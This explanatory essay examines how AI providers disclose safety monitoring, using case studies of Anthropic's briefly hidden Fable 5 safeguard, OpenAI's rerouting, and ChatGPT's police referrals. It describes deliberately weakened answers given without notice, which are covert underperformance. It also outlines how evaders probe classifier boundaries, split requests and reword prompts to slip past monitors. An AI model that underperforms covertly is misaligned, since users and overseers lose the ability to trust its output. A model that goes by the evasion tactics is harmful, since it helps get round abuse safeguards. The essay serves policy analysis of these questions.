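# Telling users about AI safety monitoring when disclosure may help evaders

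## Safety monitoring and what a provider can disclose about it

Companies that run AI chatbots forbid some uses, such as fraud, weapons development and the planning of violence, and they check for those uses through safety monitoring. A monitor is any check, by a program or a person, that a provider runs on what users do to find misuse or danger. Monitors examine conversations that many people treat as private, and they can lead to a closed account or a police visit, so users have an interest in knowing about them. The people the provider hopes to catch have an interest in knowing too, and anything the provider publishes reaches both groups. Banks, courts and social media companies faced the problem of how much to disclose before AI companies did.

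### The path of a flagged message

For example, a user might ask a chatbot to write a working exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to break in, for a known flaw in a company's login server. The user may be a penetration tester, whom the company has hired to attack its systems and report the holes, or an extortionist, and the request would be worded the same in either case. The steps below come from the documentation of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They are a composite, because the two companies' systems differ in detail.

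The request is first checked by a classifier, a program that scores how likely a message or conversation is to belong to a given category. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations, with several running at once during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, these checks cover every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. A tester who attaches a report full of attack code can therefore trigger a classifier even if the typed message contains nothing suspicious.

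OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a model, offered to developers, that gives each text or image a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories. In the worked example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the tool flags it only for violence. That flag is correct by the tool's own definition, because the violence category covers anything that depicts death, violence or injury. The score measures what the content resembles, not what the user intends to do with it. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* confirms that the company uses an internal version of the same tool on ChatGPT.

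The provider flags a message if its score is above a threshold. Other thresholds apply to a series of messages. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a business customer that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 models gets an error and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. For requests like the exploit, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may temporarily limit access once suspicious activity passes "certain thresholds". It gives no figures, and it concedes that the checks may occasionally flag legitimate security work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work, a pattern the provider can see only by looking at the messages together.

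The next step is human review. OpenAI writes in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that trained staff assess flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and then decide whether it breaks the rules, needs closer investigation or can be dismissed. For business customers covered by its retention policy, Anthropic lets only a small set of approved reviewers read flagged material and records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. A reviewer relies mostly on the conversation, which may not mention the tester's contract with the owner of the login server.

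Some consequences are automatic. On Opus 5, the exploit request may trigger a fallback that sends it to a less capable model, in this case Opus 4.8. Anthropic then shows the user a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. More serious measures affect the user's account. The user may get a warning, then a suspension or a ban, and can appeal. When OpenAI bans someone for a serious violation, it may also ban that person's other accounts. It goes to the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which a request for exploit code alone would rarely do.

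### False positives and base rates

A false positive is a flag on conduct that the rules permit, such as the tester's request. When offenders are few, false positives can make up a large share of flags even if the classifier is very accurate.

Suppose that one message in 10,000 breaks the rules, and that a classifier flags 99% of those messages and only 1% of the permitted ones. In a million messages, 100 break the rules and the classifier flags 99 of them. The other 999,900 are permitted and it flags 9,999 of those. That makes 10,098 flags, of which 99 are right, or just under 1%. In general:

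share of flags that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, the share of all messages that break the rules; d is the share of those that the classifier catches; and f is the share of permitted messages that it flags by mistake. When p is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on f than on d. Raising d to 100% adds only one correct flag to the existing 99. Cutting f from 1% to 0.01% reduces the false flags from 9,999 to about 100, so roughly half of all flags are correct.

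In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the rate of false alarms, not the share of attacks caught, limits a system that watches a network for intruders. The journal version, Axelsson (2000), gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate, yet a patient who tests positive has only a 1-in-100 chance of having the disease.

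The base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, but a plausible one. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. These are risks to the user rather than offences, and the share of messages that seek exploits or weapons could be higher or lower. At a base rate of 0.05%, about one in 21 of the same hypothetical classifier's flags would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the conversations it is looking for.

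Human review is therefore important, but it does not eliminate the problem. If reviewers were exactly as accurate as the classifier and their errors were independent of its errors, they would uphold 98 of the 99 correct flags and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about half of the people judged to be offenders would be innocent. Real reviewers have context and should be more accurate. But their errors are unlikely to be independent of the classifier's, since both can mistake a penetration tester's request for an attack. False positives are probably concentrated among people whose lawful work resembles misuse.

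### Five kinds of disclosure

"Telling users about monitoring" can mean several things, and a provider may do some and refuse others. The table applies each to the exploit request.

| Kind | What it tells | For the exploit request |
|---|---|---|
| Existence disclosure | That monitoring takes place, and who may read messages | Programs check every chat, and staff may read this one |
| Rule disclosure | What is forbidden, and what follows from a breach | Attacking systems without permission can cost you your account |
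| Method disclosure | How detection works: signals, thresholds, model details | The score above which the classifier flags exploit code, and the features that raise it |
| Event notice | That a monitor has acted on this user's request or account, and why | A cybersecurity check stopped your request and a weaker model answered it |
| Results disclosure | Totals of flags, bans, appeals and errors | How many exploit requests the provider flagged this year, and how many wrongly |

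Providers commonly disclose that they monitor use and what rules they apply. OpenAI's public page *Transparency & content moderation* says that automated tools and human reviewers monitor activity. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives consumers retention periods that might well change what they type. Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, whereas it deletes an ordinary chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. Providers disclose much less about their methods. OpenAI names the types of tool it uses, including classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with digital fingerprints of known illegal ones), but does not disclose their settings.

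Providers send event notices inconsistently. Users always receive one for a fallback on Opus 5. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users with details and reasons after enforcement, though it tells them on its help page about account warnings and closures that the notice they receive gives the reason. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a message about an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. When a provider acts without sending an event notice, the act is a silent intervention, as when Anthropic at first hid one safeguard in its model Claude Fable 5.

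Disclosed results need careful reading, though they look like the most solid of the five kinds of disclosure because they are numbers. Anthropic reported 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. So about one appeal in ten succeeded, and Anthropic reversed about 0.4% of the bans. Neither figure is an error rate, because most banned users did not appeal, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of those had broken the rules and how many gave up. The total also mixes causes, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban, which is unrelated to exploits. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives headline totals for the same months on government data requests and child-safety reports, but none on bans or appeals.

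### Who learns from a disclosure, and what they do next

Ordinary users need to know that monitoring exists and what the rules are before they type anything. A wrongly flagged user, such as a penetration tester, needs a notice that says what happened and why, or they won't know there is anything to appeal. Researchers want error rates and enough detail about the method to test the provider's claims. Regulators can require disclosures that the other groups can only request. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that, under the European Union's Digital Services Act, providers publish their moderation figures in standard machine-readable templates, with information on automated tools and complaints. Offenders can read any disclosure that is available to these other groups.

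People who learn of a monitor can respond in three importantly different ways. Evasion is continuing forbidden conduct but changing how one does it so that the monitor misses it. For example, an extortionist might split an exploit into ten innocent-looking pieces and ask for them one at a time. Deterrence is giving up forbidden conduct because one expects to be detected, as when a teenager who meant to break into the school's grading system learns that staff may read the chat and drops the idea. A chilling effect is giving up lawful and permitted conduct for fear of being watched or wrongly flagged, as when a nurse who wants to know which dose of a painkiller is dangerous decides not to ask.

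A provider that publishes more about its monitor and then sees fewer flags cannot tell why from the count alone, because several different changes could have lowered it.

The first argument for disclosure is that users cannot consent to monitoring they do not know about. A user who knows that staff may read a flagged chat can choose to discuss some subjects elsewhere. Disclosure also lets people correct errors, which are probably numerous given the base rates. It gives outsiders some leverage over the provider too, since a company is under little pressure to lower an error rate that only it knows. These arguments apply even to guilty users, who can still have a fair complaint about a secret rule.

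The argument against disclosure is that information that helps honest users also helps evaders. Anthropic says that requests such as exploit generation and penetration testing may cause a fallback, while others, such as secure coding and scanning source code for flaws, remain available. This list helps an honest developer get work done, but it also shows an extortionist what to pretend to be doing. Anthropic also advises users that, after a fallback, editing the previous message before retrying "often helps". This is decent advice for someone the classifier flagged by mistake, but it also describes probing, which means sending many trial requests and learning from the responses where a monitor's limits are.

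The companies know this, and some of their rules make probing more expensive without hiding anything. Anthropic charges for certain requests that its classifiers refuse before any output, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It charges only in biology, frontier model development and distillation (here, attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning), where it says its false positive rates are lowest. It does not charge for these refusals in cybersecurity, whether the request comes from a penetration tester or an extortionist.

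### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have long argued that a protective system should not depend on keeping its design secret. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born cryptographer, wrote that a military cipher must remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. Engineers have since applied the principle far beyond ciphers. They reason that secrets leak, and that when outsiders can examine a design, its faults get found and fixed. On this view, a provider whose monitor works only while nobody understands it should build a better one and publish the design.

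A statistical classifier fits the principle badly. A cipher's secrecy depends on a key that is short, random and easy to replace, so an opponent who has everything else gains little. A classifier has no equivalent of a key, because the trained model and its threshold, which are the design itself, determine which messages are flagged. An extortionist with a copy could rewrite the exploit request privately until its score fell below the threshold, and send only that version. Such a version will exist, since even the very good classifier in the calculation above let through one offending message in every hundred.

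A provider could try to follow the cryptographic principle of keeping only the key secret by treating the classifier's threshold and weights as the key and publishing the rest. Anthropic does something close to this when it discloses that its classifiers are fine-tuned Claude models but gives no further detail. But using a cipher does not reveal a good key, whereas every answer or refusal shows someone probing the classifier which side of the threshold their message fell on. Secrecy about a classifier therefore delays evasion, and the length of the delay can be studied through experiments and through formal models of disclosure from economics and computer science.

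Other parts of a provider's monitoring come closer to meeting Kerckhoffs's principle. Identity checks, human review and counts across a whole account all remain partly effective after the provider discloses them. An extortionist who has read that Anthropic looks for hundreds of variations on one prompt still has to use fewer variations to avoid detection.

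## Claude Fable 5: hidden limits made visible after two days

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. Fable 5 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as Claude Mythos 5, which the company was offering only to vetted partners, but it has extra safeguards. Most of these would send an event notice to any user who triggered them, but Anthropic had decided that one would give no notice at all. It abandoned that decision on 10 June and rewrote the documentation on 11 June.

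### What Anthropic announced, and where

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), listed three areas in which classifiers would intercept requests: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 instead, and Anthropic promised to tell users "whenever this occurs". It expected the classifiers to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that they would catch some harmless requests.

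The launch post left out a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described in section 1.5 of the system card, a 319-page document of test results and safety disclosures. It covered frontier LLM development, meaning work on large language models that would rival the best existing ones. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software that feeds a new model its first huge body of text), distributed training infrastructure (which spreads the training over many chips) and the design of chips for machine learning. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original wording the next day. The safeguard "will not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would answer the request itself, less effectively than it could, rather than hand it to another model.

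Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken an answer, without specifying which it used:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees.
- A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it computes an answer, which pushes the answer towards or away from some trait.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is extra training that alters or adds only a small number of weights, so a provider can cheaply keep a variant of the model that is worse at one kind of task.

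Suppose an engineer had asked Fable 5 for code to train a language model on 4,000 chips. Under the hidden safeguard, she would have received an answer that seemed cooperative, but the code might have run more slowly than the best Fable 5 could write. She would have had no way to tell whether any weakness in the code was deliberate.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A safeguard that affects three requests in 10,000 cannot wrongly flag many more than three in every 10,000 permitted requests, but any share of its flags, from none to all, could still be wrong. The affected organisations could also have met the safeguard much more often than the average customer. If they sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. AI developers probably send far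 more than average, which would lower that percentage, but some could still have met the safeguard every day.

Some press reports got the mechanism wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model when a researcher used it to build an AI, but the original card ruled that out. Distillation was a separate category, with a visible fallback from the start. The difference matters to users because a fallback gives them a known model with its full abilities, while the hidden safeguard gave them an altered Fable 5 whose abilities Anthropic had not described.

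Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard existed, which requests it covered, how many it would affect and, in outline, how it worked. That is more detail about the method than providers usually give. It withheld only the notice that would tell users when the safeguard had affected their request, so even users who had read the card and knew that Fable 5 sometimes gave weakened answers could not tell whether they had received one.

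### Anthropic's argument for silence

According to the card, Anthropic restricted this work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also constrain "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

The card did not explain why the limits were hidden. Anthropic explained this when it made them visible, in a short thread from its ClaudeDevs account, which *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced. Anthropic wrote that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", that making them robust takes time, and that invisible safeguards can be narrower. With the intermediate steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

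1. A fallback notice tells the user which side of the classifier's boundary a request fell on.
2. That makes probing easy to automate. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post written the day after the release, cites a technique from the UK AI Security Institute called boundary-point jailbreaking, which evolves prompts according to whether the classifier flags them. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.)
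3. A provider that expects such attempts has to draw the boundary well outside the requests it really wants to stop, so that a prompt that slips just past the classifier still yields nothing dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra zone a safety margin.
4. The margin consists of requests that are probably benign, so a wider margin means more false positives.
5. If users get no notice, a prober has no clear signal to follow. The provider can then make do with a thin margin, and fewer honest users run into it.

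The first two steps are well supported, since a published attack relies on this signal. The next two describe how Anthropic sets its classifiers, but widening the margin is only one response to probing. A provider can also close accounts that send hundreds of variants, or charge for refused requests, as Anthropic now does in this category. The number of extra false positives that visibility causes therefore depends on how well these other defences limit probing.

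The last step is the weakest, because silence makes the limits harder to detect but doesn't hide them completely. Training code has measurable results, so a laboratory could time the code it received, compare it with what Opus 4.8 produced for the same request, and look for wordings that brought better results. A commenter on the forum post predicted that Chinese developers would need only a few hours to learn the pattern. Another replied that someone who had never seen Fable 5's full-strength answers would have trouble recognising a weakened one. The reply seems right about casual users, but less so about a laboratory whose engineers can judge the code. Silence therefore probably made each probe slower and more expensive. How many false positives that avoids is a question for the formal models of disclosure.

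### The reversal

Objections began within hours of the release. On 10 June Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement: "We made the wrong tradeoff". From that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, as flagged requests in cybersecurity and biology did.

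The company apologised for the decision but did not withdraw the argument behind it. In the rest of the ClaudeDevs thread, preserved in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, it warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust "will unfortunately mean more false positives while we improve the classifiers". The safeguards would therefore interfere with more legitimate work, but users would know when this happened. The company also told users they could report a mistaken flag through a feedback command in Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool), a thumbs-down on the fallback in the chat app, or an appeal form for developers.

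On 11 June Anthropic revised the card. Section 1.5 of its *System Card* (2026) for the two models now describes how each route into Fable 5 handles flagged requests. The web, desktop and mobile apps send a flagged request to the most recent Opus model and show the user which model answered. The Messages API, which developers' own programs use, blocks the request by default and returns a reason in a fixed category. A developer can choose to have a fallback model answer instead, and the response then records the switch. Many people use Claude inside another company's product, and they learn of a fallback only if that company passes the information on.

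In a changelog at the front of the card, Anthropic lists the sections it altered and acknowledges that an earlier version described a different safeguard. In the new section 1.5, Anthropic omits the estimate of 0.03% of traffic and says only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. Readers can find the original wording only in copies that critics made.

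The revised card also reports that early prototypes of the hidden version caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. Anthropic therefore tracked signs of apparent distress in the model, and found no increase with the version it launched. But the prototypes show that an intervention meant to reduce one skill can damage a model's reasoning more generally. A user who encountered such damage under a silent safeguard would have assumed it was an ordinary fault.

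Anthropic then added a national security reason for the restriction. Its spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards stop Claude from eroding it, for example by optimising chips developed by foreign adversaries. The original section 1.5 had referred to the pace of AI development and to competing models, but not to national security.

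### What critics objected to

The critics Goldman quoted were objecting to a policy they had read about. None of them described noticing a weakened answer from Fable 5, as one would expect if the safeguard worked as designed. Anthropic was therefore criticised because it had published the policy. A company that weakened answers and told nobody would have drawn less criticism, so providers may have learned that admitting to a silent intervention hurts their reputation. That is a good reason to require such disclosures rather than rely on companies to volunteer them.

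The most direct problem for users was that they could not detect false positives while the limits were hidden. After the reversal, a commenter on the forum post described asking Fable 5 to check, and if possible fix, some doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The safeguard moved him to Opus 4.8. He wrote that the answer was so good that he would not have noticed the switch without the notice. This looks like a false positive, since checking a paper's mathematics is very different from building a training pipeline, and he could report it because of the notice.

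The forum post adds that Anthropic would also lose information by hiding the limits. Complaints from annoyed users helped make its earlier classifiers more precise, and users can't complain about flags they never see. This is true but a little overstated. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and says this is partly to find false positives, so its staff could have sampled flagged requests and judged them. But a sample would not have given them context that only the user has, such as the fact that a "training pipeline" was a student's coursework.

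Researchers also worried that they could no longer rely on results obtained with Fable 5. Much technical safety research involves training or modifying language models, which is close to the work that the safeguard targeted. The forum poster had asked friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their projects would trigger it, so they were very reluctant to use the model. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from one circle over a single day, but it suggests a harm that the 0.03% estimate leaves out. Anyone whose work came near the restricted area had reason to doubt every disappointing answer, including the many that the safeguard had not weakened.

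Telling users when a safeguard has intervened helps people who measure a model's abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that even the visible safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's abilities directly, but it can still report the two models' results separately. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it, for a combined rate of 22.0%. Under a silent safeguard, the testers would have had only the combined figure and no sign that it mixed two systems. Anthropic's own card also reports how often the safeguards intervened. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% against 88% for Mythos 5, and 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a refusal and fell back to another model.

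Hiding a safeguard also makes it harder to notice when its scope grows. If Anthropic had gradually widened the hidden classifier's scope, users might have sensed the model getting worse at machine learning without knowing why. The scope has shifted since June. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* now lists the development of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip, for "certain non-standard chips". That fits the national-security reason better than the original one. Because fallbacks are now visible, users can compare the notices they receive with this list and complain if they do not match.

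The objection about commercial motives is harder to assess. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the case that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still used its best model for its own frontier research, so the restriction would widen its lead. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, noted that Anthropic had used a visible classifier for cybersecurity and biology. He saw no reason it could not do the same for AI research unless it aimed to protect its market position.

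The inference is weaker than it looks, since a company motivated purely by safety would also want a limit that is hard to probe. But users can check a notice more easily than a company's motives, so hiding the limit made the suspicion worse. The reversal left most of this objection unanswered because Anthropic kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the visibility but added that dropping this category of refusals entirely would have been much better. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore his trust.

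### Why only the fourth safeguard was silent

Hiding the safeguard had a benefit for honest users. If Anthropic was right about the trade-off, an engineer doing ordinary machine-learning work was less likely to trigger the narrow hidden safeguard than the broad visible one that replaced it. The intended targets were well-funded developers who would ignore the terms of service and could replace a banned account within minutes. A warning would mostly have helped them reword their requests.

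That argument should apply even more strongly to cyberattacks and biological weapons, where evasion could do far more immediate harm, yet Anthropic chose visible fallbacks for both. The forum post raises this as a puzzle. With a hidden limit, Fable 5 could pretend to search a system for vulnerabilities and report only trivial ones, and an attacker would struggle to tell that from a real failure.

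Anthropic's public statements suggest that it may have hidden the fourth safeguard simply because it had not had time to make a robust classifier. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of testing in an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that removes all the safeguards. The cybersecurity classifier was therefore ready to withstand probing. According to the ClaudeDevs thread, Anthropic made the fourth safeguard invisible because that let the company ship it quickly with few false positives.

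The nature of the harm may also have mattered, though Anthropic has not said so. If a hospital's security engineer asks whether a server is safe and gets a deliberately superficial answer, they may leave a real vulnerability unfixed. With a visible fallback, the engineer knows to look elsewhere. In biology, a weakened answer might still contain the one step a weapons maker was missing, so a provider would rather the more capable model did not answer at all. Slowing a rival developer is different because partial success still counts, and any time the rival wastes on mediocre code serves the purpose.

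On this reasoning, silent weakening makes sense only where the harm it guards against builds up gradually, it affects few legitimate users, and a bad answer does little damage to those users. Frontier model development meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how well the classifier distinguishes a rival laboratory from a university group. It fails the third for anyone who publishes results or spends a large computing budget based on the answer.

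### False positives after the change

Anthropic had predicted that making the limits visible would bring more false positives, and its later publications allow a partial check. Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models and Anthropic suspended access for everyone, which makes the record harder to interpret. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. But Anthropic had built this classifier to block a specific bypass that Amazon researchers had found, so we can't infer from the increase how notices affected AI development requests.

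The largest improvement came in biology. At launch, Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define what the classifier should catch, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback. The 85% reduction could include some requests that the old classifier was right to stop, so it doesn't exactly measure the fall in false positives. Anthropic did check that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

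Anthropic also changed its cybersecurity safeguards in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor model, states that the new model's cyber safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5. Fable 5.1 also allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because, it said, the new model is more capable.

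The biology and cybersecurity safeguards show that a visible safeguard can become narrower with a few weeks or months of work. The penalty Anthropic described is therefore at least partly temporary, as the company itself presented it. None of this shows that the June reversal reduced false positives. Those two safeguards had been visible from the first day, so the reversal could not have caused their improvement.

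Anthropic has published almost nothing about the frontier LLM development category, the only one that changed from hidden to visible. Its help page for the Fable models lists the category among those with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. That is surprising given the warning in June, but the page gives no numbers. The rate could be higher than under the hidden version and still be lower than in cybersecurity. The original 0.03% figure does not help, because it was an estimate of how often the safeguard would act, and Anthropic has published no matching figure for the visible version. A fair test would compare the share of requests flagged before and after the change, with reviewers judging a sample from each period. The hidden version ran so briefly that even Anthropic may not have enough data for that.

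User reports may have helped refine the classifier since then. Anthropic says on the same help page that reports of wrongly blocked requests help it narrow the safeguards. That is plausible, but the company has not said how many such reports involved AI development or what it changed in response.

Anthropic's later choices are better evidence. When it released Opus 5.5, it gave the model similar classifiers for frontier LLM development and made them visible too, with a fallback to Opus 5. Anthropic has found any loss of precision from visibility tolerable enough to extend the arrangement to a second line of models.

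### OpenAI's rerouting in ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI had faced a milder version of the same complaint in September 2025. At the start of that month, it announced in the post *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. The post did not promise to tell users when this happened. Later that month, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many of them were attached to, noticed that some replies sounded as if they came from a different model.

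Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained on X that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said it evaluated each message separately and switched models only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. This falls short of an event notice, because users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask. OpenAI kept the router, and its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations listed rerouting to safer models among its improvements.

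The argument about probing is less relevant to the router, which existed mainly to give people in distress a better answer. Most people who wanted to avoid it preferred GPT-4o. Telling them about a switch would have helped some of them reword their messages to stay with GPT-4o, which OpenAI might reasonably have wanted to prevent. But OpenAI owed these customers care, so the case for keeping them uninformed was weaker than it would be for an attacker.

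Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, is a closer parallel to Fable 5. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it began rerouting requests that its systems flagged as possible cyber misuse to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI documented this practice, but Codex did not at first notify developers when their requests were rerouted. OpenAI later added a warning that gives suspected high-risk cyber activity as the reason, names the replacement model and directs the developer to a programme for verified security professionals.

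The OpenAI switches were easier to detect than Anthropic's hidden safeguard would have been. A different model has a different style and speed, so users who shared their observations could work out that they had been switched. Fable 5's users would have had far fewer differences to notice, because the weakened answers came from the model they had chosen.

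## ChatGPT: scanning conversations and reporting users to police

On 26 August 2025 OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it might report some of them to the police. The statement was one paragraph in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a long post about people in mental distress. The company wrote that when it detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team that can ban accounts. If the team finds "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI may refer the case to law enforcement. It was not referring self-harm cases, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

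### What was new in the August post

OpenAI's privacy policy already had a general clause allowing it to share personal data with the authorities to protect users or the public. Few readers would have inferred from it that staff read some chats about violence and decide whether to call the police. OpenAI disclosed this in the post, along with the test that reviewers apply. But it did not explain whether it scanned every chat, which country's police would receive a report, or whether it would tell the user.

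The practice predated the post. OpenAI's reviewers had considered reporting at least one user to police in June 2025, in a case that did not become public until the following February.

Many of the first reactions were hostile. Al-Sibai collected them for the news site Futurism in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Some critics feared that armed police would make a mental health crisis worse, and others expected the reporting to expand under government pressure. A public defender worried about lawyers who use AI tools on confidential case files. Al-Sibai also pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called for ChatGPT conversations to have the kind of privacy people get from a therapist or a lawyer. One journalist chose these remarks within days of the post, so they can't show what most users thought or whether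 anyone became more guarded. But the critics she quoted mostly thought that OpenAI would report too much, and none complained that it might report too little.

The exemption for self-harm is an unusual disclosure because it tells users what OpenAI will not do. Disclosing it has little downside for OpenAI. Users who know that OpenAI won't report suicidal messages to the police have less reason to hide suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT can direct them to a crisis line only if they bring the subject up.

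In November 2025, while resisting a demand from the New York Times for 20 million conversations, OpenAI described a planned system with stronger encryption in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy*. Under that system, only serious misuse and critical risks, such as plans to harm others, "may ever" reach a small, vetted team. Two users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The two accounts may not conflict, since OpenAI was describing a future system. But a user who reads about a small safety team could easily conclude that nobody else sees the chats.

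### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers examined it. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees then debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

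OpenAI confirmed to the newspaper that it had considered a report. A spokeswoman said the case had not met the company's criteria, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Unnamed people familiar with the debate provided the details. British Columbia has since alleged in a lawsuit that the review team recommended a report and management overruled it.

The user then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising people who return after a ban for violence, but it did not recognise this user.

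On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Police first announced nine victims, as Global News reported, but corrected the number to eight the next day. B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) counts eight victims besides the shooter. About 25 other people were injured.

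After the Journal's report, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. Two days after the meeting, on 26 February, the company's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to the minister for AI. She disclosed the second account, which OpenAI had discovered only after the police named the shooter. She also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for reporting users to police more flexible "several months ago". Under the new criteria, the company would report the account it had banned in June if it discovered that account today.

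OpenAI would not tell reporters when it made that change, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. It was "several months" before the letter, so probably before the shooting. If so, OpenAI then had on file a banned account that met its new test, and it did not go back to check. The minister seems to have noticed this gap. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported in March that he wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. If OpenAI had announced the change when it made it, someone outside the company could have asked about old cases then.

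In April Altman apologised to the town in a letter to its newspaper. He said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the killings. The police had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it, so they would have had reason to take a report from OpenAI seriously. But they already knew a good deal about her, and the attack still happened.

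### Would publishing the threshold have helped?

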